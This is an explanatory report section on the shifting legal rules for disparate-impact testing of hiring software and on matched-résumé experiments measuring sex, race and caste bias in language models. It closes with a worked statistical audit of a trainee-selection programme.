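The four-fifths rule has lost much of its federal support. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion goes further and would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job related (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under that standard, a low impact ratio would be weak evidence of liability.

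According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC has stated that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, so rescission alone would not abolish the four-fifths rule everywhere. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements.

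Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. But the Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

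The federal changes could also disrupt New York's law, which takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1 report. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending that report, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that the reporting requirement remains until there is a final rule.

State laws mostly prohibit discriminatory effects without saying how to measure them. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect. California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in a dispute but don't prescribe a statistic.

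The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their data for possible bias, but it doesn't name a measure. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU does set a threshold for pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that employers must carry out a joint pay assessment if men's and women's pay in a category of workers differs by at least 5% and objective criteria cannot justify the gap.

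| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Measure it names |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In force | Impact ratio, no pass mark |
| Uniform Guidelines | EEOC plans to rescind them | Impact ratio, 0.8 as a guide |
| Title VII | In force | None |
| Illinois and California rules | In force | None for bias tests |
| EU AI Act | Hiring duties postponed | None |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive | Adopted | Pay gap of 5% |

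None of these rules asks for mutual information or any other measure of how groups are distributed across jobs.

### Experiments with matched résumés

An audit of real outcomes can show a gap between groups but not whether group membership affected the software's output. Experimenters test this directly by changing a candidate's name or another cue to group membership, keeping the qualifications the same, and checking whether the output changes.

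In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked six mid-sized open-weight models to choose between equally qualified candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X, for an interview for each of 332,044 jobs advertised on an Indian government portal. The share of recommendations that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. The most balanced model, Llama-3.1, chose the woman 41.0% of the time. Because each job had one candidate of each sex, Llama-3.1's impact ratio was 41/59, or 0.69.

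They then adjusted each model's threshold until it recommended women for exactly half of the jobs. This equalized selection rates, but women and men were still recommended for different mixes of occupations, as in the original A and B example. The dissimilarity index across occupations ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma.

Most of the models also chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay than the jobs they chose men for. The gap ranged from about 9% for Llama-3.1 to 57% for Ministral. The older Llama-3 instead chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

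In a study published in January 2026, David Rozado gave language models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and most of the models chose the woman slightly more often.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models find résumés that match a job advertisement and summarise them for a recruiter, two steps that come before a hiring decision. They varied the names on the résumés, and sometimes the extracurricular activities, to suggest Black or white men or women. For the summaries, they tested whether features such as tone and reading ease changed. Changing the suggested sex made almost no difference, but changing the suggested race made a significant difference in up to 17% of tests, depending on the model.

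The search step was less stable. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the name on a top-five résumé, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. They call this measure exclusion. It shows that the ranking is fragile, but not that any group is at a disadvantage, since for every group as many résumés might enter the top five as leave it. Typos and changes in line breaks sometimes had as large an effect as a new name.

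They also tested whether the four groups appeared equally often among the top results. The share of tests that found a significant departure from equal frequency rose from 4% for single advertisements to 31% when they pooled the advertisements for each occupation. They attribute the increase to the larger samples, which make the test more sensitive, rather than to greater inequality.

A résumé without a name can still contain cues to the applicant's ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. A model could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped it infer sex.

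In one audit, 18 models compared each résumé containing details that suggested the candidate's ethnicity or gender with a version that had no such details, and separately scored every résumé. In the comparisons, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés suggesting Chinese men did best overall, and those suggesting Indian or Malay candidates did worst. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably help.

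Tan and colleagues also report how far the scores were from an ideal in which all the résumé versions for a job tie for the top score. On average, a group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of the jobs. This is a poor measure of bias, because a model that added random noise to every score would do badly on it even if it treated the groups alike.

Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that combined two sexes with six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions received higher average estimates than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

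However, these versions also differed in wording, with descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the names and descriptions separately. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of them. Much of the original gap was therefore a response to the stereotyped descriptions.

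In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on résumés for 14 jobs and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other Indian surnames. Some individual scores still differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B scored a weakened version of one IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" (Nadar is a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname in their data) and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". A cutoff of 73 best matched this model's own shortlisting decisions, so the surname could have changed the outcome. But the researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some favoured the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname, so they are not evidence of a consistent bias.

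### Why the results point in different directions

Changing the model alone can reverse a result, as it did with the Indian job advertisements and in résumé search. In the top tenth of search results, white women were the largest group in 48% of cases with Cohere's model but 5% with Mistral's.

The prompt can matter just as much. Llama-3.1 chose women 11% of the time when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to be disagreeable, and more than 95% of the time when they told it to be highly open to experience. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced interview-rate gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates.

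The size of the measured gap also depends on whether the model scores candidates or chooses between them. Suppose a model scores every man at 80.1 and every equally qualified woman at 80.0. If it has to choose between a man and a woman, it will choose the man every time, giving an impact ratio of zero. But among real applicants whose scores range from 40 to 100, a difference of 0.1 would rarely change who is selected. Forced choices are therefore good at detecting a slight preference but are a poor measure of how much harm it would do.

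Models can also be sensitive to the order of the résumés. Roy and colleagues showed four models a stronger and a weaker résumé, and all four chose the stronger one much more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. If an experimenter always put the woman's résumé second, a preference for the second résumé could look like a preference for women. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this.

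A hiring tool can also treat similar candidates unequally even when the average gap between groups is small. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 172,800 pairings of freelancer profiles and projects, covering every combination of the characteristics they varied. Names suggesting women or Arab men had little effect on the average rating, but the model weighted some signs of competence differently depending on the group.

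### From matched résumés to real applicants

Hoffmann and colleagues gave up representativeness to isolate the effect of each characteristic. Among real applicants, experience, education and pay expectations are related to one another and often to demographic group. Real applicants also choose which jobs to apply for, and recruiters may ignore the software.

The gap in selection rates depends on the employer's cutoff as well as the software's bias, so even a precise estimate of bias from matched résumés does not determine it. Suppose software takes two points from everyone in group B. Group A's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and B's, after the deduction, between 38 and 98. If an employer interviews everyone above 70, the selection rates are 50% and 47%, and the impact ratio is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule. If another employer interviews only those above 97, the rates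 are 5% and 1.7%, and the ratio is 0.33, which fails it.

Hiring software might also ignore names completely and still select one group much less often, because the groups differ in qualifications or because the software relies on a characteristic that is more common in one of them. An auditor who wants to know both how selection rates differ and why needs the employer's records as well as an experiment.

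### A worked audit

Suppose an employer uses software to fill a trainee programme with two tracks, data and customer service. Before calculating anything, the auditor needs one record per application, showing:

- the position and date
- the applicant's sex and race, or that the applicant did not give them
- the version of the software, the score and the cutoff in use
- the software's recommendation and the recruiter's decision
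- the job and pay offered
- any qualifications the employer says it relied on

The records must cover rejected applicants too. If the employer had several positions, the auditor would make a separate table for each before pooling the data. Here there is one position, and the audit first compares outcomes by sex.

| | Applied | Selected | Data track | Service track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
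| Women | 500 | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| Sex not given | 200 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The selection rates are 20% for men and 18% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Ten fewer women were selected than would have been at the men's rate. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.70 to 1.16, so the data are consistent with no difference but also with a ratio below four-fifths.

**Missing data.** The auditor next checks how much the 200 unknown applicants could change the ratio. If the 40 selected were all men and the 160 rejected were all women, the women's ratio would be 0.53. If the reverse were true, women would have the higher rate and the men's ratio would be 0.63. Both cases are very unlikely, but the range shows that reporting only 0.90 would overstate the certainty of the result. Following up with a random sample of the 200 would narrow the range.

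Of those selected, 65% of the men and 40% of the women were placed in the data track. The dissimilarity index is 0.25. The mutual information between sex and track is 0.046 bits, compared with about 0.004 bits expected from chance, and the G-test gives a p-value of about 0.0005. Among all applicants who gave their sex, mutual information is 0.0091 bits. Selection contributes only 0.0005 bits of this, and placement contributes the rest.

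The result is easier to explain with a selection rate for each track. The employer put 13% of male applicants and 7.2% of female applicants on the data track, an impact ratio of 0.55. If the software assigned the tracks, Local Law 144 would require the employer to publish this ratio. If recruiters assigned them afterwards, the employer could publish only the 0.90 ratio.

Data trainees earn $70,000 and service trainees $50,000. The men selected therefore earn an average of $63,000 and the women $58,000, so the difference in placement favors men.

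**Qualifications.** The employer replies that data work suits people with technical degrees, and that more of the men had one. The auditor divides the selected trainees accordingly:

| | Men on data track | Women on data track |
|---|---|---|
| Technical degree | 51 of 60 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| No technical degree | 14 of 40 (35%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

About 7 points of the 25-point gap come from the difference in technical degrees, and 18 points remain when people with the same degree status are compared. The conditional mutual information is 0.030 bits, compared with about 0.008 expected by chance, and the p-value is 0.02. The employer also put 24 people without technical degrees on the data track, so it would struggle to argue that a degree is essential.

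The auditor would repeat these steps for race and for combinations of race and sex, correct for the number of tests, and report only counts for groups too small to compare.

If the software assigned the tracks, the auditor can run the same applications through it again with men's and women's names swapped. If many people change track, the software is responding to names. If few do, it may still be responding to hobbies or activities that suggest a person's sex. The auditor can also remove those details and see whether the gap between male and female trainees with the same qualifications narrows.
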